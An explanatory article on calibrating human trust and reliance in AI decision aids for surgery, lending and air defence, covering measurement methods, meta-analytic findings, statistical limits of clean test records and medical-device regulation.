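# Trust calibration for AI decisions in surgery, finance and weapons

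## What trust, reliance and calibration mean

Trust calibration is the fit between how much a person trusts an automated system and what the system can do. It applies to anyone who works with software that proposes or carries out decisions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces the subject to the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids spread and researchers noticed that people sometimes took a machine's advice when it was clearly wrong and ignored it when it was right.

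A surgeon removing a tumour sees a line on her screen where the software suggests cutting. She can follow the line, cut somewhere else or switch the overlay off. A loan officer opens an application that the software recommends rejecting, and he can accept or overturn the recommendation. An air-defence operator sees a radar track labelled "hostile" and must decide whether to fire, perhaps within seconds. None of them can fully check how the system reached its output before acting. If they make the wrong decision, the surgeon may damage healthy tissue or leave tumour behind, the bank may lose money or a good customer, and the operator may miss a missile or shoot down a friendly aircraft.

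### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The standard vocabulary comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The surgeon needs trust because she is uncertain exactly where the tumour ends, and her trust matters because a bad cut could do harm.

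Reliance is the act of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it, whatever the person feels about the system. Lee and See linked trust to reliance using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. For example, a loan officer believes that a scoring model got most of last year's applications right. That belief makes him comfortable with the model, and this attitude is trust. He intends to follow its recommendation, and he relies on it when he signs.

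Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the system and a person's confidence in their own skill also affect whether they intend to rely on it, and a lack of time can then stop them from acting on that intention.

People sometimes rely on a system they distrust. Suppose the loan officer thinks the model is crude because he has seen it mark down people with irregular incomes who, in his experience, pay their debts. To overturn a rejection, he has to write a justification and wait for a manager to approve it. He has thirty more files in the queue, and he would be held responsible if the loan went bad, so he signs the rejection. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) allows for this case, and *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists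 saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the reasons besides trust that people rely on a system. Conversely, a surgeon may trust the overlay but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than the cut.

Researchers therefore cannot reliably predict what people will do from a questionnaire about trust, or infer what they think from a log of accepted recommendations. The literature often blurs the distinction between trust and reliance, partly because some researchers use "behavioural trust" to mean reliance.

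Lee and See sorted the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the system's record, such as how often a surgical overlay's suggested line has been in the right place. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the case. Purpose is what the designers built it for and whether it is being used for that. Because a machine has no intentions of its own, trust in its purpose is a judgment about its designers. A surgeon new to the overlay has no record to go on and has to start from purpose or from what colleagues say.

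### What calibration requires

Lee and See drew calibration as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, and the area below is distrust, where trust falls short of it.

Trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in individual cases. Lee and See therefore added resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one almost equally has poor resolution. They also added specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or only to the system as a whole. Suppose a credit model is right on 97% of salaried applicants, 60% of self-employed ones and 90% overall. A loan officer who treats every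 recommendation as 90% reliable trusts the model slightly too little on salaried applicants and far too much on self-employed ones. Trust should also change over time. A surgical overlay that works well on a clear camera image may be useless once blood covers the lens, so the surgeon's trust should drop at that moment and recover afterwards.

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, points out that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of the system's performance. Asking users whether their trust is about right only collects their opinion of their own calibration. To calibrate their trust, users depend on outcome feedback, which is learning afterwards whether the advice or action was correct, and they may get little of it. For example, when a bank turns an applicant away, the loan officer never finds out whether that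 person would have repaid.

### Relying too much and too little

In 1997, before Lee and See, Parasuraman and Riley divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. The two ways of getting reliance wrong are misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse most often to false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is.

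Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Researchers who study AI advice now mostly use the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance". Over-reliance is following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting the advice when it is right. The older terms are still used, though "misuse" is easy to mistake for deliberate wrongdoing, which Parasuraman and Riley did not mean.

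Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis stress that this requires telling good advice from bad. A loan officer who signs everything a very accurate model recommends will get excellent results, but he is merely complying, and he will sign the bad recommendations as readily as the good ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, credit the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for both acting on incorrect advice and overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. In the operating room, a surgeon might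 cut along a wrong line suggested by the software, or miss a bleeding vessel that it failed to mark.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm that performs at least as well as the alternative, often after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, where they studied why forecasters so often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate statistical one.

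*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts automation bias and algorithm aversion at opposite ends of a spectrum. This is a useful picture, but the same person can be at different points on the spectrum for different decisions. A loan officer may accept a model's routine rejections without checking them late on a Friday, yet ignore its recommendations about small restaurants because it once got one badly wrong. He over-relies on the model for the routine files and under-relies on it for the restaurants, so an average across all his files could make him look well calibrated. Making him more suspicious of the model in general would improve his decisions on the routine files but worsen those on restaurants.

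### Operators, the people affected, and institutions

Lee and See's definition assumes that the person who trusts also has the goals and the vulnerability. This fits a pilot well, since he is in the aircraft if it crashes. In surgery, lending and air defence, these are divided between different people. A surgeon, for example, decides whether to follow the AI's guidance, but the patient is harmed if it is wrong.

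Operators are the people who use the system, such as a surgeon, a loan officer or a soldier at the console. They rely on it case by case and can usually override it, which means departing from what it recommends or is doing.

Trust works differently for the patient, the borrower and the civilian affected by these systems, because they have few decisions to make. A patient agrees to the operation beforehand, accepting the surgeon, the hospital and the device more or less as a package, and cannot override anything under anaesthetic. A borrower may not know that a model was involved. A civilian under a weapon's flight path never agreed to anything, and the weapon is not there to pursue his goals, so Lee and See's definition of trust barely applies to him. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) uses a broader definition that separates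 trusting something to complete a task from trusting it not to exploit one's vulnerability, for instance by doing physical harm. The civilian can have only the second kind of trust, if he has any.

The institution is the hospital, bank or armed force that deploys the system. It relies on the system by buying it and building procedures around it. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this from individual over-reliance. A hospital that brings in AI diagnostics without adequate checks makes a different error from a doctor who follows a wrong AI diagnosis. Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, belongs at the institutional level. It refers to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people working with it, and who leave the operator with whatever the machine cannot do. Abuse can itself cause misuse and disuse. The loan officer who signs rejections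 he doesn't believe in is responding to an approval rule and a queue that the bank created.

An institution also determines who has the authority to make which decisions. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), good reliance includes being able to tell which decisions are one's own and which belong to someone else, however confidently an AI system offers to make them.

Trust does not pass automatically from one of these parties to another. Lee and See note that people trust engineers largely because of the training and regulation behind the profession, without knowing anything about the individual. A patient may similarly trust a surgical robot because of the hospital's reputation, while the surgeon at the controls doubts it. Asking whether "people" trust the robot would miss this difference.

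### Advice and autonomous action

A decision-support system recommends a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. For example, it might suggest where a surgeon should cut. An autonomous system carries out the decision itself, with or without human supervision. A robot that makes the cut while the surgeon stands ready to stop it is acting autonomously, and so is a trading program that places its own orders.

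The two cases differ in what happens if the surgeon does nothing. If she ignores the suggested line, the tissue stays uncut, and she can look again or ask a colleague. If she does nothing while the robot is cutting, the cut goes ahead. To prevent a bad cut, she has to notice that something is off, work out what the robot is doing, decide that it is wrong and send the stop command before the blade arrives. The robot's speed limits how long she has, and she uses part of that time to notice and understand what is happening before she can start to judge it.

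Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), reports that operators of the Patriot air-defence system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often incorrect. Engineers call this arrangement, in which the system proceeds unless somebody objects, management by exception.

Autonomous action is also harder to learn about safely. Lee and See observe that an operator can watch a system that highlights possible targets without relying on it, by comparing the highlights with the raw picture. People can observe automation that carries out actions only by giving it the task. A surgeon can ignore a suggested cutting line for a month and record how often it was right, but she has to let a robot cut to learn how well it does so.

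Supervising an automated system is difficult in itself. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome. In 2017, a specialist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that the role left to humans in such systems is hard to prepare for and hard to perform.

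The distinction between advice and action is less clear when outside events limit the time to decide. A weapon system's "hostile" label is formally advice, since the operator still has to fire. But if a missile is approaching, the operator may have no more time to examine the label than to veto an automatic launch.

### Why maximum trust is the wrong goal

Lee and See told designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". No system is right every time, and someone who trusts a system completely will act on all of its errors.

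If a model gives the right answer on 900 of 1,000 loan applications, an officer who always follows it makes 100 wrong decisions. An officer who catches 40 of the model's errors but wrongly overturns 20 of its correct answers makes 80, so his overrides improve the result. If he catches the same 40 errors but overturns 90 correct answers, he makes 150 wrong decisions, which is worse than always following the model. He catches 40 errors in both cases, so that count alone can't be used to tell whether his overrides help.

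If a person can't tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, and the model is more accurate than the person, always following the model gives the best results available. That is an argument for changing the person's job. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) regards an arrangement in which the AI advises and a person decides as unsuitable where people perform much worse than the AI. It describes human supervision as the more common arrangement where the system is more accurate and people can still step in when something looks abnormal. Supervisors then need help to recognise abnormal cases without becoming so wary that they lose the benefit of the system's accuracy. If they can't recognise those cases, their presence protects nobody, and the patient or borrower depends on how well the institution tested the system before using it.

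## How appropriate reliance is measured

Whether someone relied on a system appropriately depends partly on what they would have decided without it. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan, the loan officer approves it, and the borrower repays. The officer may have followed the model or reached the same view by reading the file himself, and the bank's record of final decisions would look the same either way.

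### The two-step test

Researchers measure appropriate reliance by asking for each decision twice. A person studies the case and commits to an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The design comes from older psychological research on how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the test into a pair of ratios. They discard every case where the person's first answer matches the advice, because agreement gives no clue to whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. In a yes-or-no task, the remaining cases are those where one of the two was right and the other wrong:

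- Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own first answer was wrong.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people resist when their own first answer was right.

Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge the same 100 yes-or-no loan decisions, for which the bank knows the right answers. Working alone, the officer gets 70 right and the model gets 85. Both are right on 62, only the model on 23, only the officer on 8, and neither on 7. The 31 decisions on which they disagree are the informative ones for measuring appropriate reliance.

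| Officer's first answer | Model's advice | What the officer does | Outcome | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the model | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | Holds firm | Under-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Holds firm | Correct self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 5 |

His relative AI reliance is 15 out of 23, or 65%, and his relative self-reliance is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. His final decision is right on 62 + 15 + 3 = 80 files, ten more than he managed alone but five fewer than if he had followed the model every time. If he had chosen the correct answer in every disagreement, he would have been right on 62 + 23 + 8 = 93.

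He switched on 20 of the 31 disputed files. If he had chosen those 20 at random, he could have expected about 15 correct switches and still about 80 right answers overall, so his judgment about when to switch added almost nothing.

Both ratios are necessary because anyone can score 100% on one of them. An officer who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who never switches scores the reverse. Changes to a system can also raise one ratio while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations based on examples adopted more correct advice than people who saw which features had driven the AI's answer. The people who saw examples also resisted less of the wrong advice than people who got no explanation.

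Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, participants adopted 30% of the correct advice that contradicted them and resisted 72% of the wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, the figures were 39% and 69%. The rise in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant, and the fall in relative self-reliance could easily have been due to chance. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. Reluctance to switch therefore reduced these participants' accuracy much less than it would reduce the accuracy of an officer working with a model that is right 85% of the time.

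### Telling good advice from bad

The two ratios mix two different things: how well a person can tell good advice from bad, and how willing they are to take advice at all. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates them. Here the "signal" is correct advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

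The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero, whether they accept nearly all of it or nearly none.

A separate number, c, measures a person's general readiness to accept advice. It is the average of the two z-values with the sign reversed, so it is negative when the person leans towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

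The loan officer accepts 65% of the correct advice that contradicts him and 62.5% of the wrong advice. The z-values are 0.39 and 0.32, so his sensitivity is 0.07 and his criterion c is about −0.35. He accepts advice fairly readily but can barely tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Participants in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) had nearly the opposite problem. The study pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. When the AI was right and contradicted them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people had some ability to tell good AI advice from bad but were strongly reluctant to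 switch.

If the loan officer behaved like them, he would adopt about 8 of the model's 23 useful corrections and resist about 6 of its 8 errors, getting roughly 76 answers right instead of 80. His sensitivity would be higher, but his reluctance would lead to worse decisions because the model is right in most of their disagreements. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns that researchers often conflate how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are, which would be a mistake here.

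Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice separately can also change how an apparent improvement is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, they changed people's willingness to follow advice by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. In the comparison with the larger gain, people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that explanations helped people spot bad advice.

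Sensitivity is hard to estimate for one person, because a good system gives little wrong advice to test them on. If the loan officer had held firm on 4 of the 8 files instead of 3, his sensitivity would have risen from 0.07 to 0.39. To compare two officers, a bank would need far more than 100 files from each, and it would have to know the right answers, which it usually doesn't for applicants it turned away.

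### Where the two-step test does not fit

Most software shows its recommendation as soon as the user opens the case, so the user never records a first answer. Committing to an answer may make people less willing to change it. Berger and colleagues also calculated what happens when a second person, who has seen neither the AI's answer nor the first person's, settles a disagreement. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to change their own minds. Some of that gap must come from differences between the people answering, since the first person had already got the case wrong. The second person rejected only 47% of the AI's errors, compared with 80% for people reconsidering their own answers.

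Cohen, Feng and colleagues used a one-step alternative in some experiments for *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026). They recorded how often people agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often people rejected its answer and found the correct one when it was wrong. On abstract visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model agreed with 84% of the AI's correct answers and corrected only 16% of its errors.

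Some of this apparently severe over-reliance reflects the difficulty of the puzzles. People working on them without AI got only 25% right, and many of those who went along with a wrong answer could not have found the right one anyway. The two-step test would have put these people in a separate group. The one-step version is closer to ordinary work, but it doesn't separate reliance from skill.

Neither version works when a person has to hand over a task before seeing the output, as with an autonomous system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance both before and after seeing the AI's output in the same people, 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI teammates. On some questions, the AI could buzz in and answer for the team, with a penalty for a wrong answer, and the humans could only control it by muting it beforehand. On others, the humans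 answered first, saw the AI's suggestions and then gave a final answer.

The researchers estimated how many points each team would have scored if it had muted its AI at another time or not at all. Eight of the nine teams gained by muting, but 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, often after the AI had lost the team points. When the players could see suggestions first, errors were rare, and they missed a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and abandoned a right answer because of the AI in 1.7%. But when one of their two AI teammates repeated the players' own wrong answer, they failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

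### How sure to be before following advice

The ratios count every error equally, but approving a loan that defaults may cost a bank far more than rejecting one that would have been repaid. How confident a person should be before following advice depends on these costs.

Let p be the chance that the advice is right, given everything the person knows. Let L1 be the loss from following wrong advice and L2 the loss from rejecting right advice. Following the advice leads to a loss only if it is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L1. Rejecting it leads to a loss only if it is right, so the expected loss is p × L2. Following is better when

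(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2

which rearranges to

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice cause equal losses, the threshold is 50%, and the person should follow any advice that is more likely right than wrong. If following wrong advice causes nine times the loss of rejecting right advice, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

Suppose a default costs the bank $9,000 and a lost customer costs it $1,000. If the model wrongly recommends approval, following it leads to a default, so the loan officer should approve only when he is more than 90% sure the model is right. If it wrongly recommends rejection, following it only loses a customer, so he should reject when he is more than 10% sure. A single figure for how much he relies on the model would hide this difference.

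The officer also needs the right value of p. The loan model is right on 85% of all files, but on the 31 files where he disagrees with it, it is right on 23, or 74%. His disagreement is evidence that something may be wrong. If the losses were equal, he should still follow the model on all 31, unless he found further evidence in a file. If the threshold for approvals is 90%, and the 74% holds for approvals and rejections alike, he should not approve a loan against his own judgment just because the model recommends it.

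The formula assumes that the person can only follow or reject the model's advice. If the officer can easily ask a colleague or request another payslip, that may be better than either. The formula also does not specify whose losses count. If a manager blames the officer for overrides that go wrong but never for following the model, the officer's own L1 is low, however much the bank could lose.

### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

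Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that labelling each decision by whether the advice proved correct leads to contradictions. If people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they relied on it too much. The labels also don't distinguish cases where the person and the AI were about equally likely to be right from cases where one of them was obviously more likely to be right.

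They solve this by comparing people with an imaginary decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice. This decision-maker works out the probabilities correctly and chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff. The resulting score is the benchmark, the most anyone could expect to achieve. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that combining the person's judgment with the AI's could add.

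The loan officer's baseline is 85. His benchmark is 93 if the files contain enough information to settle every disagreement, and lower if they don't. Assuming it is 93, his score of 80 was 13 short. The ideal decision-maker would have switched on 23 files, and he switched on 20. If he had made his 20 switches on the best files, he would have scored 90. He therefore lost 3 right answers by switching too seldom and 10 by switching on the wrong files. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express both as fractions of the distance between baseline and benchmark. Telling this officer to trust the model more would address only the reliance loss.

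Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments in this way. In one, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with AI help and did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve results further, which the original researchers had attributed to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

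In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from adding a human opinion to the AI's, so the experiment was poorly suited to finding successful teamwork.

The benchmark is the method's weak point. When every case is a different piece of text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on a given kind of case. If they calculate the ideal from the experiment's own results, the imaginary decision-maker already knows the answers, so the target is too high. Guo and colleagues also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and their conclusions held under both estimates.

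### What questionnaires miss

Asking people how far they trust a system is much cheaper than running any of these tests. People typically rate statements such as "the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire, usually once, at the end. These ratings measure overall attitude, but they cannot show whether people trusted the system more on the cases where it deserved it.

Two reviews from 2026 find that reported trust is a poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers can't tell from trust ratings whether people rely on a system appropriately. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir) closely examines six studies and finds that reliance did not consistently fall when reported trust did. The sample is small, and only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, reliance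 dropped less than trust ratings did. None of the six formally checked whether people's reliance tracked the system's performance.

Trust and reliance are still related. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's advice. Squaring that figure shows that trust scores account for about 18% of the variation in how much people follow advice. The scores would therefore help predict which of two large groups follows advice more, but they would often be wrong about an individual. In the same study, people with lower scores made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

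Behaviour can also change while reported trust barely changes. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, explanations raised the adoption of correct advice by nine percentage points, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. A researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour.

Confidence is also a poor measure of appropriate reliance. Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people an AI's answer to a visual puzzle, then its explanation. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy from 37% to 50% but hardly changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 49%.

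Questionnaires can still help to explain behaviour, for example by showing whether an officer who signs a rejection actually believes in it.

### Whether people and AI do better together

If people relied on AI perfectly, a person and an AI together would never do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare tasks with different scales, they expressed differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

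The loan officer fits this pattern. He gets 70 answers right alone and 80 with the model, while the model alone gets 85. The losses were concentrated in tasks like his, where people choose between set options, and in tasks where the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54 for the combination relative to the AI alone). When the person was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

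In one set of experiments, every task used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so the combination was less accurate than the AI alone. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. Berger and colleagues' data give this only limited support, since they found no systematic difference in sensitivity between strong and weak performers on the same task. Guo and colleagues' analysis offers a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. When an AI is much better than its users, they have little to add and many chances to overrule it wrongly.

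The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, so its results might not have held for the language models that followed. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

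The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. Without that comparison, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether people improve on the AI's own results. The results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any particular hospital or bank. The update leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is probably still the better guide for a conventional credit score.

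In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the update, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Human-AI combinations in the update also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as hypotheses to test in new experiments, because studies that used explanations or divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

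## How much testing justifies relying on a system

People can match their trust to a system's reliability only if somebody has measured it. The bank had the right answers for 100 files, so it could measure the loan officer's model as 85% accurate. A hospital buying a new surgical robot may have seen only a few demonstrations. Even if none of them failed, a record that short is little evidence that the robot will rarely fail.

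### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system has the same chance of failure, f, on every trial, and no trial affects the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − f)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high f would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

which gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One research robot succeeded in all eight of its trials on pig gallbladders. With that record, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 31%, because a robot that fails 31% of the time would still succeed in all eight trials about one time in twenty. A robot that fails 10% of the time would do so 43% of the time. Eight successful trials are therefore too few to distinguish a robot that fails one patient in ten from one that almost never fails.

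| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4,700.

The true failure rate may be far below the bound. After eight successes, someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the ninth trial at 10%. Engineers who understand how a machine works can often start from a better guess. The bound doesn't take such knowledge into account, so it is most useful for systems that nobody understands well.

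The required bound on the failure rate depends on how harmful mistakes are. The loan officer had to be 90% sure before approving a loan on the model's advice, so 29 clean trials would be enough, because they put the bound below 10%. If following wrong advice does 999 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold is 99.9%, and the tester needs all 2,995 trials.

A decision also counts as a test only if someone learns the outcome. A bank rarely learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so even many rejections add almost nothing to the evidence about how reliable its model is.

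### Cases the trials did not include

The bound applies only to cases like those in the trials. A robot that has operated only on healthy tissue has no record on patients with scars from earlier surgery, and a credit model tested while unemployment was low has none in a recession. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados et al., 2026) reports that developers train surgical AI on dozens of cases, too few for it to generalise well. Data recorded during operations are scarce, and most are endoscope views.

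In war, the enemy chooses the cases a system faces. Suppose a targeting system always misreads one kind of decoy, which appears in one test in 1,000. The failure rate in testing is 0.1%, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can use that decoy every time.

After a software update, a system's existing record describes only the earlier version. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, when the system had been on sale for about three years, its maker announced that it had added machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, compares reports from before and after the change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, had previously received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions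 and one injury. Since the change, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

These reports do not show that the AI caused the problems. They are often incomplete, several may describe the same incident, and the system's current owner says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury. They also do not include how many operations surgeons performed with each version, and without that number nobody can turn either count into a failure rate.

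Failures can also affect many cases at once. Suppose a trading program makes 3,000 trades over 30 calm days without a serious error. If errors depend on the individual trade, the bound is 0.1% of trades. But if they depend on market conditions that day, the program has had only 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5% of days. On a bad day it could get every trade wrong, and so could every other firm running a copy. Similarly, a hospital can usually replace one broken robot with another, but not if a faulty update has given them all the same fault, and other hospitals that received the update would have the same problem.

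### Testing in simulated operating rooms

Simulation lets researchers run thousands of trials cheaply and choose which cases to include. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mathias Unberath, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University. His team records a real operating room and builds a three-dimensional copy of it in software. They can then give the robot's software the images its cameras would capture from any position, and vary the lighting or add obstructions.

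The task was to clear away bottles and other objects after an operation. The researchers tried many variations in the digital copy, chose one version of the software, and ran it on a humanoid robot in a physical mock operating room. There the robot had to perceive the scene with its own sensors and plan its actions. In the physical test, the team could see what the digital copy had missed.

Unberath contrasts this kind of robot with existing machines that carry out a precisely specified plan, for example in eye surgery and orthopaedics. Testers can assess those machines largely by how accurately and consistently they follow the plan. A robot that chooses its next move needs testing across the anatomy, rooms and situations in which it will have to choose, because one successful run shows that it can do the task but not where it is likely to fail.

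However, 3,000 simulator runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.1% only in the simulator. If the simulated tissue never bleeds unexpectedly, no number of runs will test how the robot handles bleeding. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at ruling them out. Researchers can check how far to trust the simulator by running the same cases there and in the mock room. If the robot drops bottles in the room that it picked up reliably in the simulator, its simulated results are weaker evidence. Even if the results matched perfectly, they wouldn't show how the robot performs with different hospitals, shifts and staff, or what it does when it gets stuck.

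### What regulators ask for

A regulator could set a maximum failure rate and require enough trials to show that a system meets it. None of the main rules for surgery, lending and weapons does this.

The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, but it does not require manufacturers to test most AI-enabled medical devices on patients. Manufacturers can instead show that a device is similar to one already on the market, a route known as 510(k) clearance. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices do this by citing earlier devices that had no AI. The earlier device's record then substitutes for evidence about the new one, even though that record doesn't cover the AI.

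In an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, a team from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. They found that 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The 43% is a share of recalls, and the devices averaged about three recalls each, so the share of AI devices recalled in their first year could be different. A recall also doesn't show that the AI was at fault or that a patient was harmed. But the early recalls suggest that users are discovering faults that more testing before authorisation might have caught.

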